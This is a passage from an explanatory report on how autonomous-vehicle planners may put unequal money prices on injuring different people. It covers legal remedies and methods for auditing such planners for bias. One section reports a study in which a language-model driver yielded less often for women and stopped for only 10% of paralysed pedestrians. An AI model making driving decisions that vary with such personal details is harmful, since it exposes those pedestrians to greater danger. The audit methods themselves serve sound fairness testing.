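Twenty years later, in 2024, another agency, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, issued guidance that doubled the value per statistical life for people under 18, to $26 million. The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Final Guidance for Estimating Value per Statistical Life* (2024) explains that wage studies cannot supply a figure for children because children have no jobs and control little money. The commission instead relied on surveys in which people say what they would pay.

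It withdrew the guidance on 24 February 2026 and went back to one value for all ages. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2026), the evidence came from only four surveys, including ones of parents in Milan and Orlando, and none of them concerned product accidents. Another objection in the notice is that a person's value would halve on their eighteenth birthday. In the speed model, that halving would raise the risk by 68% on a street used only by people of that age. A planner that judged age by camera could also mistake a tall fifteen-year-old for an adult.

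Counting healthy years also disadvantages disabled people. Health economists score a year in poor health as less than a full year. If a wheelchair user's years count as 0.7 each, their harm price falls by 30% and the planner creates 31% more risk near them. The Department of Transportation avoids this by using healthy years only to compare injuries, so a broken spine has the same price whatever the victim's health was before.

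### The highest price for everyone

An operator that already uses unequal harm prices could apply the highest one to everyone. Nobody would then get less care than before, whereas averaging the prices would give high earners less protection. The planner would also not need to estimate anyone's income.

The highest price is hard to choose because a chief executive earning $20 million a year would set it for a whole city. An operator would probably exclude the top earners, as the September 11 fund did at the 98th percentile. For deaths, the regulators' value of $14.2 million makes this choice mostly unnecessary. On the assumptions behind the earlier table, a 40-year-old's death would cost the operator that much only if the victim earned about $850,000 a year.

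The two approaches are much closer for disabling injuries. The disabled child's award in that table was $8.02 million, just under the $8.42 million price of a critical injury, but it was $14.19 million at the lowest discount rate considered earlier. An operator using the regulators' prices could therefore still be less careful around children than the damages owed to them would justify.

### A limit on the risk to any group

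A limit on risk does not need a harm price. The operator or a regulator sets the most risk that any group may bear, and the planner minimises cost within that limit. This protects people even if someone enters the wrong harm prices, but the planner will still raise risk up to the limit when doing so lowers cost. If it still measures cost by expected payouts, poorer people will usually be the ones exposed to the maximum risk.

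Whether the limit applies to each trip or to the people who live along the route matters a great deal. If each trip has a one in 10 million risk of causing an injury, a street with 10,000 trips a day would have about one injury every three years, and a street with 1,000 trips a day would have about one every 27 years. A limit per trip treats the two streets as equally safe, though residents of the busier one face ten times as much danger.

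Someone also has to define the groups. If the limit covers all pedestrians in a city, the planner can meet it on average while a few streets have most of the injuries. Very small groups avoid this, but they have so few injuries that it would take years of accident data to check whether the planner meets the limit. Until then, the operator would have to rely on the planner's own predictions.

### Safety rules without a price

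Engineers could rank the planner's aims instead of giving them money values, for example by putting people's safety first, then property, then traffic law, then speed. The operator would have no price list for a jury to see, and the public might accept the ranking more easily.

Strictly ranking safety above speed doesn't work, because every movement carries some risk to people and the planner would never let a vehicle leave the depot. Engineers have to add thresholds, such as treating a risk below one in 10 million as acceptable, or set a speed for each kind of street.

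Any such rule implies a price for injuries. On the one-mile street in the speed model, a planner would choose 20 mph if an injury cost $3 million and 25 mph if it cost about $1.23 million. If the rules set 20 mph in one district and 25 mph in another with identical streets, the operator has in effect priced injuries 2.4 times as high in the first district.

Recent changes at the EPA show another way of going without a price. The agency had long valued a life at about $11.7 million, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues Jaw-Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life* (2026). In January 2026 it stopped putting a money value on deaths prevented by limits on fine particles and ozone, two common air pollutants. The agency wrote in its notice that the old estimates gave the public "a false sense of precision", as quoted in Hirji's *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits*.

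The EPA still counts what its pollution limits cost industry. Its spokeswoman told the Los Angeles Times that declining to put a money value on health effects does not mean ignoring them (*EPA says it will stop calculating healthcare savings*, 2026). The Mother Jones opinion piece *Trump’s EPA is using this sneaky tactic* (2026) argues that later decisions proved this false, because the agency had extended the approach to other pollutants and stopped estimating how many lives its rules would save.

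An official can consider the health evidence alongside the costs. A planner whose objective prices time but not injuries, and which has no separate safety rule, ignores injuries, so in the speed model it would go as fast as it could.

### The two streets and the two routes again

The table below uses the earlier example of two one-mile streets, on which injuries cost the operator $3 million and $1 million. The operator still pays those amounts, whatever price its planner uses. All figures are for 10 million trips on each street, and an hour of the vehicle's time still costs $18.

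| Planner's rule | Injuries, $3m street | Injuries, $1m street | Average time per trip | Payouts | Payouts plus cost of time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Expected payouts | 1.00 | 2.28 | 158 seconds | $5.28m | $21.12m |
| $2m for everyone | 1.36 | 1.36 | 163 seconds | $5.42m | $21.69m |
| $3m for everyone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 180 seconds | $4.00m | $22.00m |
| $3.78m for everyone, the regulators' price of a severe injury | 0.84 | 0.84 | 191 seconds | $3.37m | $22.43m |
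| Expected payouts, with a limit of 1.5 injuries on each street | 1.00 | 1.50 | 169 seconds | $4.50m | $21.36m |

Using the average price of $2 million makes the two streets equally safe but raises injuries on the $3 million street by 36%. Using $3 million everywhere avoids this increase. It prevents 1.28 injuries and costs the operator about $880,000, net of the payouts it avoids. A 20 mph rule on both streets would give the same result.

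The limit leads to fewer total injuries than the $2 million price, 2.50 compared with 2.71, and costs the operator about $320,000 less. But people on the $1 million street still face 50% more risk than people on the other street, so someone who cares about equal treatment might not prefer the limit.

For the two routes, which take equally long, the results over a million trips are as follows:

| Planner's rule | Trips on the first route | Injuries, first route | Injuries, second route | Payouts |
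|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Expected payouts | 0 | 0 | 2 | $2.0m |
| Any equal price | 1,000,000 | 1 | 0 | $3.0m |
| No route with more than 1.5 injuries per million trips | 1,000,000 | 1 | 0 | $3.0m |
| At most one injury in each neighbourhood | 500,000 | 0.5 | 1 | $2.5m |

Limiting the risk in each neighbourhood spreads the danger, but injures on average 0.5 more people than sending every vehicle along the safer route. An equal harm price gives the lowest total number of injuries, but puts all of the risk on the people along that route.

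The level of the price matters when the routes take different times. Suppose the safer route takes five minutes longer, which costs $1.50 a trip. At an equal price of $1 million, the planner would take the more dangerous route. At $2 million it would take the safer one, adding about 83,000 hours of travel for each injury prevented. Under the limit of 1.5 injuries per million trips, vehicles would have to take the safer route even if it took an hour longer.

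### Why an operator might go back to unequal prices

Using $2 million for everyone costs the operator just under 3 cents a trip in the street example and $1 a trip in the route example. A rival that used expected payouts could keep the difference or charge lower fares. An operator that believes in equal harm prices could therefore still drop them after losing customers, unless its rivals had to use them too.

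Lawyers may also advise against writing down any price, given the earlier evidence that mock jurors punish companies more for using a higher value of life. *Corporate Risk Analysis*, which tested almost 500 people eligible for jury service, suggests that jurors start from that value when they set damages. An operator that recorded a price of $14.2 million for each person might therefore pay more in damages than one that recorded no price.

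In *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, Viscusi (2015) blames this hostility for the failures at General Motors, which in 2014 recalled millions of cars with faulty ignition switches. He argues that car companies had learned not to analyse risks systematically. In *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions*, he proposes a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for companies that use the regulators' value of a life. This would remove a reason to avoid equal prices. But the calculation depends on the chance of a crash as well as the harm price, and a safe harbour should not protect a company that used the right price but carelessly underestimated that chance.

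### Changing what the operator pays

The most direct legal change would be to award every victim the same sum for the same injury. The operator's cheapest speeds would then be equal on both streets, without anyone regulating its planner. Avraham recommends blended tables, and reforms such as California's restrict some adjustments for race and sex, but neither makes awards equal between a surgeon and a cleaner. With equal awards, the surgeon's family would have to insure the rest of their income themselves. The operator's expected payouts could still differ if some families were less likely to claim.

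Other proposals separate what the injurer pays from what the victim receives. Shavell (2019), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, starts with a collision in which two people each lose $25,000. Under ordinary strict liability, each pays the other $25,000, so each is still $25,000 worse off, as if there were no liability. Each therefore bears only half of the $50,000 total loss and has too little reason to buy a safe car or to drive less.

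Shavell would make A and B each pay the $25,000 to the state instead. Each then bears their own loss and pays for the other's, a total of $50,000, which is the full cost of the accident. The rule also works if manufacturers pay the state and pass the cost on to owners as a charge per mile. People would insure against their own losses, which Shavell considers a cheaper way to compensate them than lawsuits. A and B could save $50,000 between them by hiding the accident, so the rule depends on automated vehicles recording their movements and reporting crashes.

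This argument is weaker for pedestrians. Shavell accepts that ordinary strict liability may already work tolerably well where one side causes the harm and the other suffers it. Paying the state also does not by itself make harm prices equal. Shavell's basic model assumes that everyone loses the same amount. If the state charged for each victim's actual losses, including lost earnings, a planner would face the same unequal prices as before.

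Money paid to the state does not have to match anybody's loss, so a legislature could fix one charge per death and one for each grade of injury. It could use some of the money to compensate pedestrians who have no insurance, since they would still have good reason to avoid being hit. But reimbursing both sides of a two-car collision would bring back the problem that Shavell set out to solve.

The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Yeon-Koo Che proposed a more flexible version in *Decoupling Liability* (1991) to reduce the cost of lawsuits. The injurer pays one sum and the victim receives another, which can be higher or lower. Suppose half of all victims sue and the injurer pays $2 million each time, so the expected payment is $1 million per accident. If a smaller award cut the share who sue to a quarter, a payment of $4 million would keep the expected payment at $1 million with half as many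 lawsuits. They concluded that the injurer's payment should be as high as possible, which allows the award to be lower.

The same method could equalise harm prices. An operator would pay $3 million for every injury. A high earner would receive all of it, while a low earner would receive $1 million and the state would receive the other $2 million. But if 80% of high earners and 50% of low earners claimed, the operator would expect to pay $2.4 million for injuring a high earner and $1.5 million for injuring a low earner. Cutting awards to discourage lawsuits would probably widen this gap, because lawyers already turn down cases with low damages.

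Private settlements are another weakness. If a court would make the operator pay $3 million, with $1 million going to a low earner and the rest to the state, the operator and the earner could settle for $2 million instead. Both would be better off and the state would get nothing. The law would have to charge the operator for settlements as well.

Fines could avoid several of these problems. Viscusi argues that regulators should base penalties on the value of a statistical life. A fine equal to $14.2 million minus what the operator had already paid would make every death cost the operator the same amount, whereas a flat fine would leave the dollar gap between victims unchanged. For the deaths in the earlier table, the fines would be $11.48 million for the high earner, $13.44 million for the low-wage worker and the full $14.2 million for the retired person. An operator that paid a family less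 would owe the state more, so it would gain nothing from a low settlement or from a family that never claimed.

This would have to apply whether or not the operator had broken a rule, so it would work more like a charge than an ordinary fine. It would also need a reliable record of every accident. The police hear about nearly all road deaths but miss many injuries, and an operator could still save money by not reporting an injury.

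### What equal prices leave unequal

People can face unequal risks even when the planner uses equal harm prices. If two streets are identical but one carries three times as many vehicles, the people living on it face three times the risk. An operator may send vehicles through a poor district because it built its depot on cheap land nearby, and residents would still face the risk from this traffic even if the planner treated every pedestrian identically.

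Worse roads have a similar effect. Suppose one street has no pavement and is twice as dangerous as another at the same speed. With equal harm prices, the planner in the speed model drives 16% slower on that street, but the risk is still 19% higher. Only a better road, or a limit on risk, would remove the rest of the difference.

The price of time can also bring income back into the planner's decisions. If an operator valued its passengers' time by what they earned, a passenger whose time was valued at $36 an hour would travel 19% faster than one whose time was valued at $18, and would create 68% more risk for people outside the vehicle. An operator that wants income to have no effect on risk has to check the price of time as well as the price of harm.

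An equal price also gives less protection to people whom the vehicle detects poorly. If its software underestimates the probability of injury to people in wheelchairs by 20%, the effect is the same as lowering their price by 20%, and the risk to them rises by about 18%.

Unequal prices can also return through insurance premiums that vary by area, as in the earlier example. If an insurer charged $3 a trip for the first route and $2 for the second, routing software that added up the premiums would choose the second, more dangerous route, whatever harm price the vehicle's own planner used. The operator has to pay the premiums, but it can leave them out of the software and instead enter expected injuries multiplied by the same price per injury on both routes. At $2 million an injury, the software would count $2 of expected harm for the first route and $4 for the second.

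Targets for managers are harder to keep out because nobody has to enter them into software. In the table of streets, using expected payouts leads to more injuries than using a price of $2 million for everyone, but total payouts are about 3% lower. A manager rewarded for reducing the claims bill would therefore have a reason to return to unequal prices, and the lower payouts would appear as an improvement in the company's accounts.

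## How to test a planner for unequal treatment

Equal harm prices do not guarantee equal risk, so an auditor has to check both the planner's objective and how the vehicles drive.

### Reading the objective

The auditor first lists every number in the objective that is in money or derived from it, including harm prices, the price of time, tolls, premiums and any cost per mile. The list must cover the fleet's routing software as well as the software in each vehicle. It also includes any table of speeds by district, since such a table can hide prices, as in the earlier example of two speed settings. For each number, the auditor asks who supplied it, what data they used, and whether it varies by place, hour or kind of person.

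Claims and settlement data need particular attention, since operators have good reasons to keep them. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes research that compared liability claims against Waymo, the robotaxi company, with a benchmark for human drivers adjusted by zip code. Over 25.3 million miles, injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers overall. This comparison is a reasonable use of claims data, although it misses victims who never claim. But if engineers chose between versions of the software by comparing the cost of claims, the payouts would act as harm prices.

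When the planner contains a trained model, reading the code will not show whether past payouts affect its driving. The auditor can test this by having the operator double every past payout in the data for one district and repeat the training and tuning. If the vehicles then drive differently there, payouts are affecting the planner, even if nobody can explain how.

### Changing one thing at a time

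A swap test runs the same simulated scene twice with one feature changed. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, write the rule as a formula:

if r(s₁) = r(s₂) and p(s₁) ≠ p(s₂), then π(s₁) = π(s₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two scenes, r stands for features such as speed that stay the same, p for protected characteristics such as age or sex, and π for how the vehicle drives. To look for unequal harm prices, an auditor could make these changes:

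- Replace an adult pedestrian with a child or an older person who follows the same path at the same pace.
- Replace new parked cars with old ones of the same size, because a taller car would hide more of the pavement.
- Load the same street under the map coordinates of a richer or poorer district, keeping the speed limit.

In each run the auditor records the vehicle's speed, when and how hard it brakes, and how close it comes to the person. Small differences in the set-up can spoil the comparison. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports 150 simulated cases in which the vehicle left more clearance when it started with more distance available. If the vehicle were a few metres closer when the child appeared than when the adult did, the child would seem to get worse treatment.

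The tools for these tests already exist. *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model* (2026) connected Autoware, a complete open-source driving system, to the CARLA simulator. It compared CARLA's own pedestrians, who behave the same way every time, with pedestrians who react to traffic as people do. CARLA's own pedestrians suit swap tests better because they are predictable. With the reactive pedestrians, an auditor would have to run each pair many times, since a brief hesitation can change the rest of the run.

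Tang and colleagues tried their method on the driving system built into a commercial simulator. They put a woman in front of a fast-moving car and a girl in the lane to its left, and the car tended to hit the girl. The system may have given less weight to harming the girl, or it may have steered away from whatever was directly ahead. Swapping the pedestrians' positions would distinguish between these explanations.

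The most extensive swap tests so far concern language models. Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (*LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, 2026) wrote descriptions of 3,157 street scenes with a pedestrian about to cross. They added a detail about the pedestrian, such as being wealthy or using a wheelchair, and asked four models whether the car should stop. Three of the models nearly always stopped for most groups. The fourth, Qwen-3, stopped 92% of the time when the description left out gender and 61% of the time for women, and its answers also varied with wealth. It stopped for only 10% of pedestrians described as paralysed. It may have assumed that a paralysed person would not step into the road, in which case the low rate would reflect a dangerous mistake rather than a low price on harm to paralysed people.

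Changing only a person's race or gender is harder with photographs, because photos of two different people usually differ in setting and lighting too. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) avoids this problem by editing only the facial features related to race and gender. Differences between groups remained across the tasks as a whole, but their size varied greatly from task to task. One task asked the models to recommend a salary, which is similar to estimating lost earnings.

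One possible remedy is to filter out personal details before the model decides. Yoldas and colleagues found that models tended to stop more often without these details, although Mistral stopped less often without information on gender.

### Telling a safety reason from a price

A vehicle should sometimes treat people differently. In *VLM-VPI*, Pu, Xie and Liu (2026) designed a planner whose braking distances are 1.4 times as long for children, and 1.2 times as long for older people, as for other adults. Children move less predictably, and older people take longer to cross. In simulation, these margins reduced conflicts by 60% for children and 54.5% for older people, compared with using one margin for everyone. Despite this benefit, the planner would fail Tang and colleagues' rule if the auditor counted age as a protected characteristic.

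The auditor therefore has to ask whether a vehicle slows down as much as the extra danger warrants. Suppose a child is 1.5 times as likely as an adult to be injured at any given speed. In the earlier speed model, a planner that drives at 22.1 mph past adults should drive at about 20 mph past children if both have the same harm price. If it drives at 21 mph past children, the prices it is using have the ratio

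D(child) / D(adult) = (1 / 1.5) × (22.1 / 21)⁴ = 0.82.

The vehicle slows down for children but still prices their injuries 18% lower. This result depends on the estimated danger to children. If they were only 1.2 times as likely to be injured, the same speeds would imply almost equal prices. The auditor should take the estimate from independent injury data, because an operator could otherwise explain away a low price by understating the danger.

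A planner that calculates injury risk separately from the price of harm is easier to test, because an auditor can give it identical injury predictions for a child and an adult. Any remaining difference in how it drives must then come from another part of its objective.

### When the vehicle misses the person

If a car's detectors miss some groups of pedestrians more often than others, it can look to an observer as if the planner puts a lower price on harming those groups. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on street photographs. On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults, probably in part because children look smaller in the images. At night, they missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men.

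For skin tone, the average difference was 0.44 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The Argument's *No, Waymos aren't racist* notes that an early draft reported a 7.52-point gap, which disappeared in the published version. It also notes that these detectors are not Waymo's, and that Waymo uses lidar and radar, which do not depend on skin colour. A detector that misses someone in one photograph may also find them in the next, so these rates don't measure how often a vehicle fails to see a person at all.

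A pedestrian's posture also affects detection. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors on about 195,000 pedestrians in 31 European cities. Detectors missed people with their legs together more often than people in mid-stride, by 6.8 percentage points on average. Hiding a joint in the lower body raised the miss rate by 21.1 percentage points. An auditor who swapped a walking adult for a standing older person would therefore measure posture as well as age. Parked cars can hide pedestrians' legs, so a street lined with them could be more dangerous whatever its residents earned.

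To find the cause of a difference in treatment, the auditor can repeat the scene and give the planner everyone's true position, bypassing the cameras. If the difference disappears, the vehicle needs better detection.

The pass mark also has to apply to each group separately. In an example from *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a system misses light-skinned people once in 10 billion cases and dark-skinned people twice in 100 million. With equal numbers of each, the system meets an average limit of about one in 100 million, even though it misses dark-skinned people 200 times as often.

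### Comparing areas on real roads

Driving logs can reveal differences that nobody thought to simulate. The auditor compares speed, braking and clearance in richer and poorer areas, on streets with similar layouts, speed limits, traffic and numbers of pedestrians. But if the operator sends more vehicles through a poor district, controlling for traffic hides the extra danger to residents. The auditor should therefore report risk per resident as well as risk per trip or per encounter with a pedestrian.

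Raw crash counts don't measure the risk per trip, because they also depend on the number of trips. *Real-Time Driver Safety Scoring Through Inverse Crash Probability Modeling* (2026) found that 35.3% of the American crashes it studied happened in rush hour, when there are more trips, but the risk per trip was no higher than average.

Road danger is already unequal without automated vehicles. In 2018 the age-adjusted American pedestrian death rate was 3.6 per 100,000 for Black people and 1.8 for white people, according to *QuickStats* (2020). Poorer people are disproportionately likely to die in road accidents, which *Road safety, health inequity and the imminence of autonomous vehicles* attributes partly to worse roads, fewer nearby trauma centres and older cars. *The Impact of Streetlight Placement on Trends and Disparities* reports about 33 pedestrian crashes between 2016 and 2023 in a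 Boston census tract where 80% of residents were people of colour, and about 21 in another where 29% were.

Someone who compares only injury counts could blame a fair planner for these differences or excuse an unfair one. Suppose a poor street is twice as dangerous as a rich one at the same speed, and human drivers injure twice as many people there. A planner with equal harm prices would injure 1.19 times as many people on the poor street, as in the earlier example of a street without a pavement. If a planner injures 1.5 times as many, that implies a price about 27% lower on the poor street, even though the ratio is smaller than for human drivers.

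A victim's home address may not show where the collision happened. *Unequal risk* found that injured pedestrians in Cali, Colombia, were concentrated in poorer residential areas, while deaths clustered in a few dangerous districts, which were not necessarily where the victims lived. An auditor should record both the home address and the collision site.

### Why injuries are too rare to count

Even a correct comparison of injury rates needs a great many injuries. Suppose the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a 1.5-fold difference, using the usual 5% significance level. With equal exposure in two areas, the approximate number of injuries needed in each is

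n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln 1.5)² ≈ 96.

The more dangerous area would have more of the injuries, so the expected numbers are closer to 80 and 119. Waymo reports 7 crashes that injured pedestrians over its 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026, compared with 93 expected from human drivers. At that rate, its vehicles would need to drive about 7.7 billion miles before there were enough pedestrian injuries for the test. To detect the 21% difference in risk calculated earlier from typical American census tracts, the auditor would need about 430 injuries in each area.

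Crashes that injure anyone are more common, but they provide less information about pedestrians. Rear-end collisions between vehicles account for 88 of Waymo's injury crashes, and the title of Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* suggests that human drivers often cause them.

Speed is much easier to measure. In the speed model, a 21% difference in risk corresponds to a speed difference of about 1.4 mph at 22 mph. If speeds on comparable streets vary with a standard deviation of 4 mph, about 130 independent trips in each area would be enough to detect that difference. Repeated trips along one street are not independent, so the auditor would need data from many streets. A large fleet could supply it within days.

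Near misses are the other substitute. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) classifies an encounter between vehicles as a near-crash if they came within half a second of colliding, as high risk if within one second, and as risk if within two. An auditor would have to check how well such bands predict injuries to pedestrians. The vehicle's own log cannot record a near miss with someone it never detected, so the group it detects least reliably could look safe. Using roadside cameras to record near misses would avoid this problem.

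### What operators publish

Waymo publishes more than its competitors, but it breaks its results down by city, severity and crash type, not by neighbourhood income or victim age. Its downloadable files include the miles driven in different parts of each city, so a researcher could match those areas to census incomes and then try to locate each crash. Victims' ages would be harder to obtain because the federal reports behind the data give only the worst injury in each crash, not a list of the people hurt.

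According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, other companies disclose little or no mileage, and no national rule requires them to. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) therefore compares the mix of crash types, which does not require mileage but cannot show crash rates. If pedestrians made up a larger share of an operator's crashes in poor districts, that would be a reason to investigate but would not prove unequal treatment.

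Results can also depend on what counts as a crash. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers crashes a person would typically report to the police, and Waymo had 68% fewer of these than human drivers. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco (Streetsblog SF, 2026). In Waymo's own figures for injury crashes, the reduction was instead larger in San Francisco, at 90%, than in Phoenix, at 71%. The two sets of figures cover different periods, but differences in police reporting may also explain part of the reversal. The same problem could arise when comparing a rich and a poor district of one city.

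### What each result calls for

The table lists the probable cause and remedy for each finding an auditor might make. Several findings can apply to the same planner, so the auditor should repeat the tests after each repair.

| Finding | Probable cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A money term varies with the victim or the area | Unequal prices in the objective or routing software | Use one price per injury and keep area premiums out of routing |
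| Driving changes after someone alters past payouts and retrains the model | Prices learned from claims | Train the model to predict injuries, and set the price separately |
| Speed changes when only the map coordinates or the age of parked cars changes | A proxy for income | Limit these inputs to predicting injury, then repeat the swap |
| The difference disappears when the planner knows everyone's true position | A detection gap | Improve sensors and training images, and set a limit for each group |
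| The vehicle slows down less than the extra danger warrants, even with true positions | A low price or a poor forecast of injury | Compare the forecast with injury data, then correct whichever is wrong |
| A language model's decision changes with an irrelevant personal detail | Bias in the model | Filter out that detail or replace the model |
| Vehicles drive equally carefully everywhere, but far more of them pass through poor districts | Routing or the location of depots | Limit the risk per resident, or move the traffic |
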